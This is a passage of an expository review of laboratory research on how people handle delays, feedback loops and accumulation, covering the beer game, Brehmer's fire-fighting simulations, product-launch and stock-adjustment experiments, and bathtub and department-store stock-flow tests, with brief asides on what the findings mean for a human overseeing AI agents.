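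Distrust therefore explains part of the bullwhip effect, but not the low weight players put on the supply line. Most players continued to neglect their orders under way even when the best policy required counting them, and even when their partners were computers that made no mistakes. Players might still have doubted that the computers would behave as the researchers promised, but this seems unlikely.

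### Playing twenty times

Participants in all these experiments played once. Martin, Gonzalez and Lebiere, in *Learning to Make Decisions in Dynamic Environments* (2004), argued that they did badly simply because they had too little practice. The researchers had 13 students play the distributor in the standard game 20 times, placing 1,040 orders instead of 52. Computers played the other roles and passed on whatever orders they received. The students earned bonuses for meeting increasingly strict cost targets. One student dropped out, and the researchers excluded another as an outlier.

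The remaining 11 began like everyone else, with a shortage, then too much beer, then another shortage. Their costs fell until about the ninth game. By the twentieth, they had mostly stopped overshooting and kept their stock close to zero for much of the year. They had also begun to build up stock before customers increased their orders. Demand doubled in week 5 of every game, so some of the improvement came from remembering one demand pattern. A player who knows when demand will rise can prepare without understanding delays any better. But she still has to learn not to over-correct afterwards, and the students seem to have learned this too.

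To rule out simple memory, Fu and Gonzalez varied the timing of changes in customers' orders in *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making* (2006). In every game, orders rose from 4 cases to 8, fell to 4 and then 2, and returned to 4, but each change could come up to two weeks early or late. Players could still learn that a fall would follow the rise, but not exactly when. Twenty people played 20 games in the same role, again with computer partners. Their average cost fell from $372 in the first game to $153 in the eleventh and $91 in the twentieth.

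Fu and Gonzalez asked half of the players to think aloud in three of the games. In the first game the players talked mostly about their stock and the latest order from the wholesaler, and mentioned using the supply line 2.1 times on average. In the last game they mentioned it 6.6 times, and they planned ahead 7 times, up from 0.5 in the first. This is the most direct evidence that practice can correct the error Sterman identified. But it comes from what about ten people said while they played, and Fu and Gonzalez did not estimate β from their orders.

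In a second experiment with 20 new players, Fu and Gonzalez removed most of the information about the other positions from the screen, leaving the player's own stock, her supply line and the orders reaching the retailer and herself. The first game cost $218, compared with $372 in the first experiment, but after about ten games the two groups' costs were level. More information about the other players helped in Croson and Donohue's experiment because those players had human partners, whose stocks gave warning of what they would order next. The computers in Fu and Gonzalez's game only passed on orders, so their stocks were mostly a distraction.

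Sterman's 1989 claim was milder than the view both papers on practice attribute to him, which is that people lack the mental equipment to control such systems. He gave the example of inexperienced drinkers, who keep drinking because the last few glasses haven't taken effect yet. Most learn to allow for the delay, because the results come within hours and are very noticeable the next morning. He doubted that people learn as well in business, where a manager may leave her job before the results arrive.

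The practice experiments fit that account fairly well. The players played twenty simulated years, received a total cost at the end of each one, and started again from the same position. Their partners never panicked. A wholesaler would need two decades to get the same experience, and the market would change in the meantime. An overseer of AI agents could get closer to the players' conditions if she could replay a finished job in a copy of the system, see what her approvals led to, and try again.

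## Brehmer's fire-fighting experiments and the delays people miss

Beer game players deal with slow orders, slow deliveries and nervous teammates at once, so their results can't show which delay causes their problems. Brehmer's forest fire simulation lets researchers study the delays separately. The participant plays a fire chief who stays at a command post, learns about fires from a spotter plane and sends out crews.

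In NEWFIRE, the version Brehmer used in the 2000s, the forest is a grid of 18 by 18 squares with a base in the middle. A burning square turns red. The chief clicks on one of eight crews and then on the square where he wants it. The crew moves one square per time unit (10 or 20 seconds, depending on the experiment), spends one more unit getting ready, and then fights the fire in its own square. A second crew in the same square doesn't help. Meanwhile the fire spreads with the wind, and if it reaches the base, the chief loses.

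### The right response to each delay

Travel time is part of the time constant, the time an effect takes to build up. If a fire starts one or two squares from the nearest crew, that crew can put it out before it spreads. But a fire that starts five or six squares away will cover four squares by the time anyone arrives, so the chief has to send four crews while it is still burning in only one.

Dead time, the wait before crews set out, has the same effect as extra distance. The fire grows during the wait as well as the journey, so the chief should send more crews, and sooner.

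Late reports need a different remedy. The chief's information about his crews is out of date, so a crew he believes is fighting a fire may have finished some time ago. Sending more crews doesn't correct this. He does better to leave more decisions to the crews, because they can see the fire in front of them.

### Noticing a delay without understanding it

In a 1991 experiment by Brehmer and Allard, participants acted as fire chiefs and fought fires with and without delayed feedback. According to Fu and Gonzalez (2006), in *Learning to Control Dynamic Systems*, participants consistently reported that the results of their actions came late, but most couldn't work out what kind of delay it was and fought the fires the same way as people without one. Hsiao and Richardson add that the delay didn't lead participants to delegate more, use different information or take longer over decisions. Practice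 may have changed the information they used, but not how much they delegated.

Neither account gives the number of participants or the size of the loss, so the experiment is better evidence of how people behave under delay than of how much delay worsens their results. The finding on decision time is also uncertain, because people took longer to decide under delay in another of Brehmer's experiments, from 1990.

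Warning people about delays beforehand didn't improve their performance in a study Brehmer published in 1995, according to Hsiao and Richardson. Funke (1995), in *Experimental Research on Complex Problem Solving*, describes a simpler task with which Heineken and colleagues found the same in 1992. Participants controlled the temperature of an artificial system for 1,200 rounds. Feedback came immediately, a little late or very late, and the researchers told half of the participants in advance which to expect. Control got worse as the delay grew, and the warning made no difference. But even people with the longest delay eventually learned to control the temperature, so the delay seems to have slowed their learning without preventing it.

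Warning a chief that results will come late teaches him little if he has already noticed the delay, and he still doesn't know whether to send more crews or to delegate. Hsiao and Richardson cite two studies in which performance improved when researchers explained how the delay worked. Participants tried to control the behaviour of a simulated person in one (Berry and Broadbent, 1988) and made capital investments in the other (Wang, 1994). Neither task involved a fire, so this is only indirect evidence that an explanation would have helped Brehmer's chiefs.

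### Controlling a system without being able to explain it

The evidence that chiefs misunderstood the delay comes partly from what they told the researchers, and people can sometimes control a system that they can't describe. The best-known case is a simulated sugar factory that Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent used in 1984. In each period the participant sets the size of the workforce, and she tries to keep output at a target such as 9,000 tons. Nobody tells her the rule, which is

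output = 2 × workforce − previous output + a small random error,

with the workforce in hundreds and output in thousands of tons.

If the previous output was 7,000 tons and we ignore the error, 800 workers will make 9,000 tons (2 × 8 − 7 = 9), and 900 workers will then keep output there. If she goes straight to 900, output will alternate between 11,000 and 7,000 tons for as long as she keeps the workforce at that level.

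With practice, people got better at hitting the target but no better at answering questions about how the factory worked. Sanderson suspected they hadn't practised enough. In a 1989 experiment with up to two days of practice, control and knowledge improved together, but Sanderson also measured knowledge in a new way, so the two sets of results are hard to compare.

Delay seems to make a system harder to explain. People answered questions about Berry and Broadbent's simulated person better when he reacted to their latest action than when his reaction lagged. Telling people to search for the underlying rule helped them when the reaction was immediate but worsened their performance when it was delayed.

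People can also explain a system better than they control it. Funke and Müller had some participants operate an unfamiliar system while others watched someone else do it. The watchers later drew better diagrams of how the variables were connected, but they controlled the system worse than those who had practised. But Berry found that people who watched an experimenter run the sugar factory learned neither to control it nor to answer questions about it. An overseer who reads an AI agent's log is in much the same position as the watchers.

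Brehmer and Allard's chiefs still performed poorly. They did not change how they fought the fires, as they would have if they had adapted to the delay without being able to say how.

### Delays in plain view

Chiefs in Brehmer's earlier experiments coped with travel time by sending many crews quickly. Brehmer and Nählinder asked whether the chiefs were adjusting to the delay or just sending whatever crews they had.

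Ten students fought 28 fires each. Eight fires started close to the crews and needed one crew, eight started far away and needed four, and the other twelve were included to make the fires less predictable. On average, the students sent 4.2 crews to distant fires and 3.2 to close ones. They were right to send more crews to distant fires, but they sent about three times as many as needed to close ones.

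The students also made the delay matter less by spreading their crews across the map during the 40 seconds before each fire started. By the time it broke out, they had moved almost all eight. Brehmer and Nählinder point out that cities do something similar when they require fire stations within a few minutes of every building. An overseer could similarly approve only changes she can quickly undo, so she doesn't have to estimate how long a problem will take to appear.

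In a second experiment, Brehmer and Nählinder told 40 other students not to move any crews until a fire had started. Over 20 fires, the students learned to send more crews in the first time unit, increasing the average from 1.6 at the start to 2.5 at the end. A perfect chief would also average 2.5, by sending one crew to each close fire and four to each distant one. But the students sent about the same number to close and distant fires. Those who lost the least forest had sent more crews to every fire, regardless of distance.

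The measure covered only the first ten seconds, and sending a crew took two clicks, so some students may have run out of time before sending four. But that doesn't explain why students sent too many crews to the close fires.

The base burned down in 84 of 800 runs (about 11 per cent), compared with 2 of 280 in the first experiment. Brehmer and Nählinder attribute the difference to moving the crews in advance, and add that the first experiment was harder because 43 per cent of its runs had two fires. But by their own description of the design, only 7 of the 28 runs (25 per cent) had two fires. In the second experiment, 35 per cent of runs had two fires, and the clock ran twice as fast. Moving the crews early probably helped, but the comparison overstates how much.

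Brehmer and Elg then made the task easier. Their 46 students gave only the first orders for each fire, and every fire needed either one crew or two. In 60 training fires, students who got it wrong had to watch the program play out the right answer. In one training condition, 80 per cent of the fires needed two crews, and in the other, 80 per cent needed one. All the students then faced 30 test fires without feedback, 15 that needed one crew and 15 that needed two.

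| Training | Sent two crews when the fire needed two | Sent two crews when the fire needed one |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly two-crew fires | 92% | 49% |
| Mostly one-crew fires | 73% | 16% |
| Perfect play | 100% | 0% |

Brehmer and Elg conclude that the students did not learn the time constants. This conclusion seems too strong, as they partly concede in their discussion. The two groups chose the right number of crews for about 72 and 79 per cent of the test fires, whereas guessing would give 50 per cent.

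They explain the errors as a habit of playing safe, because sending an unnecessary crew does little harm, while sending one too few lets the fire escape. This fits the group that trained mostly on two-crew fires. But the other group sent too few crews (27 per cent of the fires that needed two) more often than too many (16 per cent of those that needed one). Both groups tended to send the number of crews that had usually been right in training, and the tendency to send two was stronger. A mixture of habit and caution would produce this pattern.

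### Detecting, diagnosing or acting

The fire chiefs in Brehmer and Allard's experiment noticed the delay, so they must have failed later, either in working out what kind of delay it was or in acting on that knowledge. For dead time and late reports, the evidence points to the first explanation. The chiefs couldn't say what kind of delay they faced, and warnings didn't help, but explanations of how a delay works did help in other tasks.

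But diagnosis can't be the whole problem, because the students in the travel-time experiments could see the crews crossing the map and still sent the wrong number. Brehmer and Nählinder think people may understand that they must act early and in force, but can't handle the quantities, such as how far a fire will spread in six time units. They recommend measuring the two abilities separately. They also cite a 2003 study by Jensen and Brehmer as evidence that people struggle to control even simple dynamic systems.

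A direct test would need three groups of chiefs. The first would learn only that their reports will be late, the second would also learn what kind of delay this is, and the third would also learn to delegate. If the second group did as well as the third, the chiefs' main obstacle would be diagnosing the delay. Hsiao and Richardson's review suggests the second group might do worse. Teaching people decision rules helped in nearly every study it covered, but explaining how the system works had mixed results.

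The people who played fire chief in the travel-time experiments were all students, and their sessions lasted four hours at most. Real fire chiefs have told Brehmer that most fires are alike and they know what to do without much thought, but that a few, about 5 per cent according to some, are very difficult. Long experience may therefore teach chiefs to handle common fires well without preparing them for the rare difficult ones.

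Funke describes two studies that compared experienced people with novices in other microworlds. Reither compared technical advisers with about ten years' experience in developing countries to postgraduates starting their first mission there. The advisers were more decisive but kept to standard strategies when conditions changed, and both groups did terribly. In the other study, managers did better than students at a simulated aid job in Africa, but the managers were also 25 years older on average.

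Laboratories are also calmer than command posts. When Dörner and Pfeifer tested people on a version of the fire task, those who heard loud noise succeeded as often as those who worked in quiet. But the noise group made different mistakes, such as sending the wrong number of crews and reacting to events instead of anticipating them.

Microworld scores are also often unreliable. Funke notes that the same person's results on two occasions often agree poorly, partly because people learn and partly because early decisions change the situations they face later. A small experiment with such a noisy measure can easily miss a real difference. This matters most for the findings of no difference, which much of the argument here relies on: that chiefs behaved the same with and without a delay, that warnings didn't help, and that students sent as many crews to nearby fires as to distant ones.

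## Experiments that vary feedback strength, delay and practice

Sterman's and Brehmer's participants did badly at tasks that contained delays and feedback loops, but they may have been confused by the rules or needed more practice. An experimenter can test this by changing only the strength of one loop or the length of one delay. If people misperceive feedback, they should fall further short of a good result as the loop gets stronger, whereas if the screen or the rules confuse them, they should fall short by about the same amount however strong the loop is.

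### One product launch in five versions

Sales of a new product often grow faster and faster and then collapse. Atari's video game sales rose from $35 million in 1976 to over $2 billion in 1983, but the company lost $539 million that year and its owner sold it without receiving any cash. *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets* (Paich and Sterman, 1992), a working paper that became a journal article in 1993, tested whether misperceived feedback could produce this pattern.

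Their simulated market has two main loops. Recent buyers recommend the product, which brings in more buyers and more recommendations. But each sale uses up a potential customer, and when few are left, sales drop to replacement purchases. Stronger word of mouth makes sales peak higher and earlier. A longer-lasting product makes sales fall further after the peak, because customers seldom replace it.

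Each participant ran a firm for ten simulated years and set a price and a target for production capacity every quarter. Actual capacity followed the target with an average delay of four quarters, whether the target went up or down. A firm that couldn't fill its orders lost customers to a competitor, which the computer ran by simple rules. Unit costs fell by 20 per cent each time the firm's total output doubled, which tempted participants to cut prices and expand quickly. That strategy works when word of mouth is weak and customers replace the product often. Otherwise it uses up the pool of customers sooner and leaves the firm with factories it doesn't need.

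The participants were 122 students at MIT, mostly MBA students with several years of business experience. They were taking a course on system dynamics, so they had more reason than most people to think about feedback. Nearly all of them played five versions of the market, which differed only in the strength of word of mouth and how often customers replaced the product. They did the task as homework over ten days, with no time limit on any decision, and earned bonus points for profit.

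Paich and Sterman compared them with a benchmark rule that set the price at 1.25 times unit cost and chose capacity like this:

target capacity = 0.5 × D × (1 + g)^2.88 × (B/C)^0.83

D is the industry's sales last quarter, g is the growth in those sales from the quarter before, B is the firm's order backlog and C is its current capacity. Suppose the industry sold 1 million units, 10 per cent more than the quarter before, and the firm's backlog equals its capacity. The rule then sets a target of about 658,000 units. If the backlog is 20 per cent larger than capacity, the target rises to about 765,000. The rule doesn't account for the competitor's plans or the coming fall in demand, so Paich and Sterman expected even a poor player to do as well as the rule.

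The benchmark rule beat the participants in 492 of 565 trials, or 87 per cent. The participants' average profit was under 24 per cent of the benchmark's. With the weakest feedback (weak word of mouth and frequent replacement), they earned $605 million on average, about two-thirds of the benchmark's $922 million. With the strongest feedback, they lost $121 million, while the benchmark made $229 million.

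One participant's log of his first trial, in the hardest version, illustrates how this happened. He planned to grow at the market's pace, but orders grew much faster than he expected. He repeatedly raised his capacity target until it reached 5 million units, promising himself three times that he would never add more. Orders peaked at about 2.7 million units a quarter. His capacity peaked a year and a half later at 3.7 million, just as orders reached their lowest point. His losses reached $475 million, and he wrote "Fire the CEO." He had also followed the competitor's price cuts while he had more orders than he could fill.

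Most participants did the same with prices. They kept them close to or below the competitor's, which made the boom stronger and the bust worse. Charging more during the boom would have raised profits and slowed the growth in demand, and lower prices during the bust could have kept their factories busy.

The benchmark is less naive than its formula suggests, because Paich and Sterman chose the exponents 2.88 and 0.83 by searching for the values that earned the most across the same five versions. No participant could do that, so someone who had the right idea but reacted too cautiously would still have lost to it. This is mainly an objection to the size of the gap. It doesn't explain why the gap was so much wider when feedback was strong, since the same rule and exponents were used in all five versions. The result also held with other benchmarks.

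### Higher scores without more insight

Paich and Sterman report that participants earned 13 per cent of the benchmark's profit in their first trial and 63 per cent in their fifth. The figures derived from their statistical table are lower, about −12 and 54 per cent, possibly because those estimates adjust for differences between participants and versions. Participants improved a great deal by either measure, but their average profit was no higher in the fifth trial than in the fourth, and only 17 per cent beat the benchmark in their last trial.

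Paich and Sterman distinguish surface knowledge, such as remembering that demand reached about two million units last time, from insight into how the loops and delays produce the boom and bust. Practice could have taught the students either one, and both raise the average score, so these averages alone don't show that the students came to understand the market. Insight should help most where feedback is strong, so if the students had gained it, the gap between the easy and hard versions should have shrunk with practice. Paich and Sterman found no sign that the gap shrank.

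On its own, this test could have missed a modest gain in the hard versions. About 23 people played each version at each stage of practice, and individual results varied so widely that a group's average could easily be off by 20 points or more.

The participants' decisions are better evidence. Paich and Sterman fitted a rule like the benchmark to each trial, and on average it explained 87 per cent of the variation in capacity targets. The rule's weights measure how strongly a participant reacted to each piece of information. A 10 per cent rise in demand raises target capacity by 10 per cent if the weight on demand is 1, and by about 3 per cent if it is 0.32.

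| Reaction to | Benchmark rule | Participants, trial 1 | Participants, trial 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current demand | 1 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Growth in demand | 2.88 | −0.06 | 0.09 |
| Backlog relative to capacity | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.43 |

Practice made people respond more to their backlogs and a little more to growth, but less to current demand. They relied instead on what they remembered from earlier trials, and the starting estimate behind their capacity targets rose from about 300,000 units in the first trial to nearly 900,000 in the fifth. One student planned his last trial around the sales he expected after the boom. He immediately built capacity of about 2 million units and kept it there until the thirtieth quarter, although orders rose above 5 million.

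This worked fairly well because all five versions had the same number of potential customers. A manager who launches a toy after a chain saw can't assume that, and her memory of the last product could mislead her badly. She would also find it harder to ignore the angry customers and unfilled orders.

These results seem to conflict with the beer game experiments on practice, in which players learned to take more account of their supply line. Those players had twenty attempts at the same chain, and their costs were still falling around the ninth game. Paich and Sterman's participants had five attempts, each at a different version, so they may have stopped too soon. *Performance and learning in a simulation of oil industry dynamics* gives this idea little support. Its participants made a set of investment decisions six times, and all four groups levelled off at a similar point, about 30 per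 cent below a benchmark rule. Nobody has shown what people would learn from ten or twenty attempts at changing versions.

### Separating feedback strength from delay

The product launch experiment varied the feedback loops but not the delay in building capacity. *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (Diehl, 1989) varied feedback strength and delay in a much simpler task. Participants controlled a factory's production for 30 steps and tried to keep its inventory at zero. They were charged for any gap between inventory and zero, and twice as much for changing production. Part of sales followed a random path, and the rest depended on the participant's own production.

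If the strength of this link is +0.6 and she makes 10 more units per step, sales rise by 6, so her inventory grows by only 4 units per step. If the strength is −0.6, sales fall by 6 and her inventory grows by 16. With a strength of +0.6 and a delay of four steps, her inventory first grows by 10 units per step, as if the link didn't exist. Growth then slows to 4, but by that time she may have stopped expecting any change.

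Diehl combined five strengths with delays of zero, two and four steps, which made 13 different conditions, because a link with no strength has no delay. Thirteen MIT students started the experiment, and nine finished all the trials. Their scores are the lowest possible cost divided by their actual cost, so a perfect score is 1. The averages below combine the three delays:

| Effect of 10 more units of production on sales | Average score |
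|---|---|
| 6 fewer | 0.48 |
| 3 fewer | 0.59 |
| None | 0.70 |
| 3 more | 0.62 |
| 6 more | 0.49 |

People did worse as the link between production and sales got stronger in either direction, though the statistical evidence was fairly weak, especially when production increased sales. The length of the delay made almost no difference. Excluding the condition with no link, the average score was 0.55 with no delay, 0.55 with a delay of two steps and 0.53 with a delay of four.

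Diehl told participants the strength and delay of the feedback before every trial, so they didn't have to work these out. He suspected that they knew about the feedback but didn't adjust their decisions enough for it. This fits a later finding in *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002). When explaining their decisions, participants mentioned the features that made the task complex but still couldn't deal with them. Brehmer's chiefs often couldn't tell which delay they faced, and these results suggest that telling them would not have fully solved the problem.

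Diehl's study found no effect of delay, but the evidence is weak. The study had only nine participants, and its measure was noisy, with costs more than 100 times the minimum in 4 of the 117 trials. It also delayed only a side effect of each decision. Production changed the inventory immediately, so participants could see the main result without waiting, whereas beer game players wait weeks for a delivery.

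In the published study, *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (1995), Diehl and Sterman instead reported that performance got worse with both stronger feedback and longer delays, so it is a mistake to cite the early report as evidence that delay is harmless. The effect of feedback strength is the more secure result because it appeared in both versions.

### Whether prices correct the errors

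Markets could correct mistakes like these. If every firm builds too much, prices fall, customers buy more and firms stop building. Paich and Sterman's participants could set their own prices, but they barely changed them in response to a backlog or idle factories, even with practice. Market correction is more plausible when buyers and sellers trade with one another, because prices can then respond to a shortage even if no single person plans for it.

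Kampmann and Sterman (2014), in *Do markets mitigate misperceptions of feedback?*, ran experimental markets that varied how prices were set and how complex the task was. Markets improved performance, but it stayed well below the best achievable. Greater complexity still reduced performance substantially under the different pricing methods.

Kampmann and Sterman then estimated a decision rule for each participant. The rules were not fully rational, but a simulated market of people who followed them reproduced the main features of the experimental one. Participants' timing and their comments during play suggested that they dealt with harder tasks by leaving things out, above all how other people in the market would react to them.

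This may be why prices didn't help more. A market can average out errors if some people order too much while others order too little. It has much more trouble if everyone forgets the same delay, because the errors then go in the same direction. Kampmann and Sterman's evidence fits this explanation, though they did not test it separately. The result limits how widely the laboratory findings apply, since someone who watches a price, or another signal that responds to a shortage, should do better than someone who doesn't.

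### Quick returns and prior beliefs

Participants in the product launch knew they were trying to steer one product through a boom, but managers also have to choose between strategies, some of which take much longer than others to produce results. *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* (Rahmandad and Gary, 2020) used a simulated service firm to study this choice in two experiments, one with members of the general public and one with experienced managers. Earlier simulations had suggested that delay alone could lead a systematic learner to a poor strategy.

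The conference paper *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance* describes what appears to be an early version of the experiment with the general public. Participants chose how much to pay a firm's staff and how to organise their work. Two strategies could do well. The "low road" of low pay and simple, standardised jobs saved money quickly. The "high road" of high pay, training and teamwork eventually earned 50 per cent more, but its costs came first, so profits fell before they rose. The researchers wanted to know whether delay might help explain why fewer firms take the high road than its benefits would seem to justify.

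The researchers recruited 859 people online, of whom only a third passed a strict test of attention and understanding. Of those who passed, 249 completed the experiment attentively. They made decisions for 24 simulated quarters in each of four practice rounds and watched the firm's profits change. At the end they chose the strategy they thought would earn the most in the long run, and the researchers paid them according to how good it was. Some participants had longer delays between their decisions and the consequences than others, and some had random variation in their results.

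Longer delays moved people's final choices away from the high road, towards lower pay and simpler work, and reduced the profits of the strategies they chose. Random variation hurt people with short delays but made almost no further difference to those with long delays, perhaps because they already had trouble linking results to their decisions.

Delay had a clear effect on average, but it does not predict individual behaviour well. Delay, random variation and personal background together accounted for between 3 and 7 per cent of the differences between people in their strategies and profits. Some people with long delays found the high road, and some with short delays didn't. The test at the start makes inattention or confusion an unlikely explanation, but it excluded most of the people who signed up.

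Rahmandad and Gary found that longer delays pushed experienced managers towards quick returns too. They also found that people tend to keep the strategy they first thought best, because late and uncertain results seldom clearly refute their beliefs. A manager who is sure that well-paid staff cost more than they bring in may try higher pay, see profits fall and give up too soon, as the simulated plant manager did with her improvement programme.

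The managers had more confidence in their prior beliefs than the general participants did, and they did worse when the simulated firm worked in a way that contradicted those beliefs. An experienced manager's confidence helps when her beliefs are correct and results are late and noisy, because she won't abandon a good strategy after a bad quarter. But late results also make it hard for her to tell whether her beliefs are correct.

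The two effects can also conflict. A manager who already believes in training and good pay has a reason to keep investing in them, but the early losses push her towards the low road. Her choice presumably depends on how strong her belief is and how long she has to wait for results.

Rahmandad and Gary add that delay and uncertainty can make firms more alike. If managers learned similar things at similar business schools, and delayed results rarely change their minds, they will settle on similar strategies. So when every firm in an industry does the same thing, the firms may have found the best way to work, or they may have stopped looking for a better one.

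### A better reward now and worse rewards later

In Rahmandad and Gary's simulation, a participant must know something about service firms. Psychologists have studied the same conflict in tasks with only two buttons, which make it easier to see what a person has learned. In a typical task, one button always gives the higher immediate pay, but each press of the other raises the pay from both buttons for a while.

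For example, let h be the number of times in the last ten choices that someone pressed the long-term button, and let the payoffs be

short-term button = 9 + h
long-term button = 4 + h.

The short-term button gives 5 more points than the long-term button on every choice. But each press of the long-term button adds 1 point to each of the next ten choices, so giving up 5 points now yields a net gain of 5. Someone who always presses the long-term button gets 14 points per choice, compared with 9 for someone who always presses the short-term button.

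Switching to the long-term button is discouraging at first, as it was for the overseer who changed to thorough fixes. Someone who has always pressed the short-term button gets only 4 points on her first long-term press, returns to her usual 9 on the sixth, and doesn't make up the points she lost until the eleventh.

Neth, Sims and Gray (2006), in *Melioration Dominates Maximization*, tested whether frequent feedback about the best achievable performance would help people overcome melioration, the tendency to choose whichever option gives the larger immediate reward. In a version of the task with probabilistic rewards, participants still favoured that option. The feedback showed them that they were falling short, but not which of their choices had caused it.

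Gureckis and Love (2009), in *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Pains*, showed some participants a cue that changed with the underlying state of the task (h in the example above). These participants were more able to resist the short-term option and find the better strategy.

The cue may help because it sums up the learner's past choices in one number. The last ten choices can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences, and without the cue, a learner who doesn't know the rule can't tell which differences between them matter. Only the number of long-term choices matters, and it has just eleven possible values, from 0 to 10. A cue that shows this number lets the learner see her position and watch it improve. She can notice that the pay from both buttons rises as the cue moves in one direction, and then look for the button that moves it that way. The overseer of the shop's agent would get similar help from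 a count of the quick fixes whose errors are still to come.

But the cue has to be reliable. In another 2009 article, *Learning in Noise*, Gureckis and Love added random variation to either the cue or the rewards. Variation in the cue made the best strategy much harder to find than the same amount of variation in the rewards did. In some conditions, variation in the rewards even helped, because it led people to try the other option more often.

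## Tests of how well people understand accumulation

Most of the tasks so far combined accumulation with delays, feedback loops or both, so a poor result doesn't show whether people understand accumulation itself. Researchers can test that on paper by showing people how much flows into and out of something over time and asking what happens to the amount inside. This test has no delays or feedback loops.

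In a well-known test published in 2000, Linda Booth Sweeney and John Sterman showed MIT graduate students a picture of a bathtub and graphs of the water flowing in and out, and asked them to sketch how the amount of water in the tub changed. The flow patterns were simple, but fewer than half of the students got it right, according to *Why don’t well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman, 2008).

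### The department store

Cronin and colleagues used a similar question about a department store. A graph shows how many people enter and leave each minute. Participants say when the most people entered, when the most left, when the store was fullest and when it was emptiest. The short version of the task has these numbers (participants saw only the first three columns, in one format or another):

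| Minute | Entering | Leaving | Change | Total change since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | +5 | +6 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +7 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | +2 | +9 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +10 |
| 6 | 9 | 7 | +2 | +12 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 0 | +12 |
| 8 | 7 | 9 | −2 | +10 |
| 9 | 4 | 13 | −9 | +1 |
| 10 | 7 | 11 | −4 | −3 |
| 11 | 10 | 15 | −5 | −8 |
| 12 | 8 | 12 | −4 | −12 |

The questions can be answered without working out the last column. The store fills while more people enter than leave, so it is fullest around minute 7, when the two numbers are equal. (The researchers accepted answers one minute either side.) It then empties, and it is emptiest at the end because it loses far more people after minute 7 than it gained before.

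The original version covers 30 minutes. Cronin and colleagues gave it to 173 students on a systems course at MIT's management school. All of them had taken calculus, and 71 per cent had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. About 95 per cent correctly said when the most people entered and when the most left, so they could read the graph. But only 44 per cent correctly said when the most people were inside, and only 31 per cent said when the fewest were.

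### The correlation heuristic

The most common mistake was to say that the store was fullest when it was filling fastest (minute 2 in the table above). In the 30-minute version, 29 per cent of the students made this mistake, and about as many said the store was emptiest when it was emptying fastest. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, in which people assume that a stock follows the shape of its inflow or net flow (inflow minus outflow).

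Assuming that a stock follows the same pattern as its net flow works if the flow grows exponentially, because the stock then grows exponentially too. The assumption fails when the flow's trend reverses. From 1950 to 2005 the American federal deficit and the national debt rose together, with a correlation of 0.80, but the debt, like a household's, keeps rising as long as there is a deficit, even a shrinking one.

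People make the same mistake about climate change. Suppose the world emits 100 units of carbon dioxide a year and nature removes 50. If emissions fall by 30 per cent, they still exceed removals by 20 units, so the amount in the atmosphere keeps growing. Fischer (2015), in *Understanding Dynamic Systems and Non-linearity*, cites research in which people learned that emissions were twice as high as removals and still tended to think that a 30 per cent cut would lower the concentration.

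The heuristic doesn't account for every wrong answer. Of the 97 students who missed the fullest minute, 50 chose the minute of fastest growth, but 29 ticked a box saying the answer couldn't be determined. They may have thought they needed to know how many people were in the store at the start, which the question didn't include. That number doesn't affect when the store is fullest, but wanting it is understandable. If all 29 had found the right minute when given that number, the success rate would have been 61 per cent.

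### Other displays, stories and incentives

Cronin and colleagues then tried to find out whether something about the test, and not accumulation, was causing the trouble. They gave the 12-minute version to another MIT class in four formats:

| Format | Students | Found the fullest minute | Found the emptiest minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line graph | 63 | 52% | 41% |
| Bar graph | 64 | 69% | 55% |
| Table | 78 | 54% | 45% |
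| Text | 59 | 47% | 42% |

They concluded that the format was not to blame. But with about 60 students per format, the bar graph's 17-point advantage over the line graph on the question about the fullest minute was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the experiment can't rule out that a better display would help somewhat.

The format also changed the kind of mistake students made. Among those who failed to identify the fullest minute, 44 per cent of students with the line graph chose the minute of fastest growth, compared with 16 per cent with the bar graph and 3 per cent with the table. The widest gap between two lines is easy to see, but in a table a student has to calculate it. Without this tempting answer in view, most students still didn't find the right one. In the table group, 58 per cent of those who got it wrong said that the answer couldn't be determined.

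A more familiar story didn't clearly help either. Cronin and colleagues gave 47 Carnegie Mellon undergraduates the 30-minute graph as a story about a store, a bathtub or the distance between two cars. Only 28 per cent found when the stock was highest, including 3 of the 13 people with the bathtub. Groups this small could reveal only a large difference.

In another experiment, 32 undergraduates at George Mason University could leave as soon as they had answered everything correctly, and otherwise had to stay for an hour. On their first attempt, 16 per cent found the fullest minute, compared with 19 per cent of a group without this incentive. The researchers then told the 32 students which answers were wrong and let them try again. By the end of the hour, 81 per cent had found it, though some may have done so by eliminating one minute after another.

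The most worrying result came from a warm-up exercise. Every minute, ten people enter a store that starts empty and five leave, and participants write down how many are inside after each of the first five minutes. The correct answer is 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. Of 37 undergraduates, 18 got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5. A few may have misread the question as asking for each minute's change. But in the simple graph that followed, none of the 18 found the minute when the store was fullest, whereas about half of the others did.

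### The dispute over the test format

Helen Fischer and her Heidelberg colleagues Christina Degen and Joachim Funke think these tests underestimate people. In *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task format*, Fischer and Degen make three objections. Finding the highest point on a line is easy, so the students who said when the most people entered may not have understood the graph. Drawing a graph is a separate skill from understanding what it represents. Rows of numbers encourage people to calculate instead of comparing the inflow with the outflow.

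Fischer and Degen tested 277 people aged 18 to 75, though Fischer's thesis gives the sample as 170. Some tasks reversed the usual question: participants saw how a stock changed and had to draw an inflow and an outflow that would produce that change. In the original format, which shows the past inflow as a line but the outflow as a single dot, 16 per cent succeeded. When the researchers also gave the starting stock and drew both flows as lines, 40 per cent succeeded.

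Results changed even more in the written version of the department store task. Fischer and Degen added one sentence saying that 32 people were inside at the start, and the success rate rose from 40 to 80 per cent. The initial number has no bearing on when the store is fullest or emptiest. Fischer concludes that participants were trying to keep a running total and didn't know where to begin. The conference abstract *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task design* reports that about 80 per cent answered correctly in a purely verbal format, without graphs and with few or no numbers.

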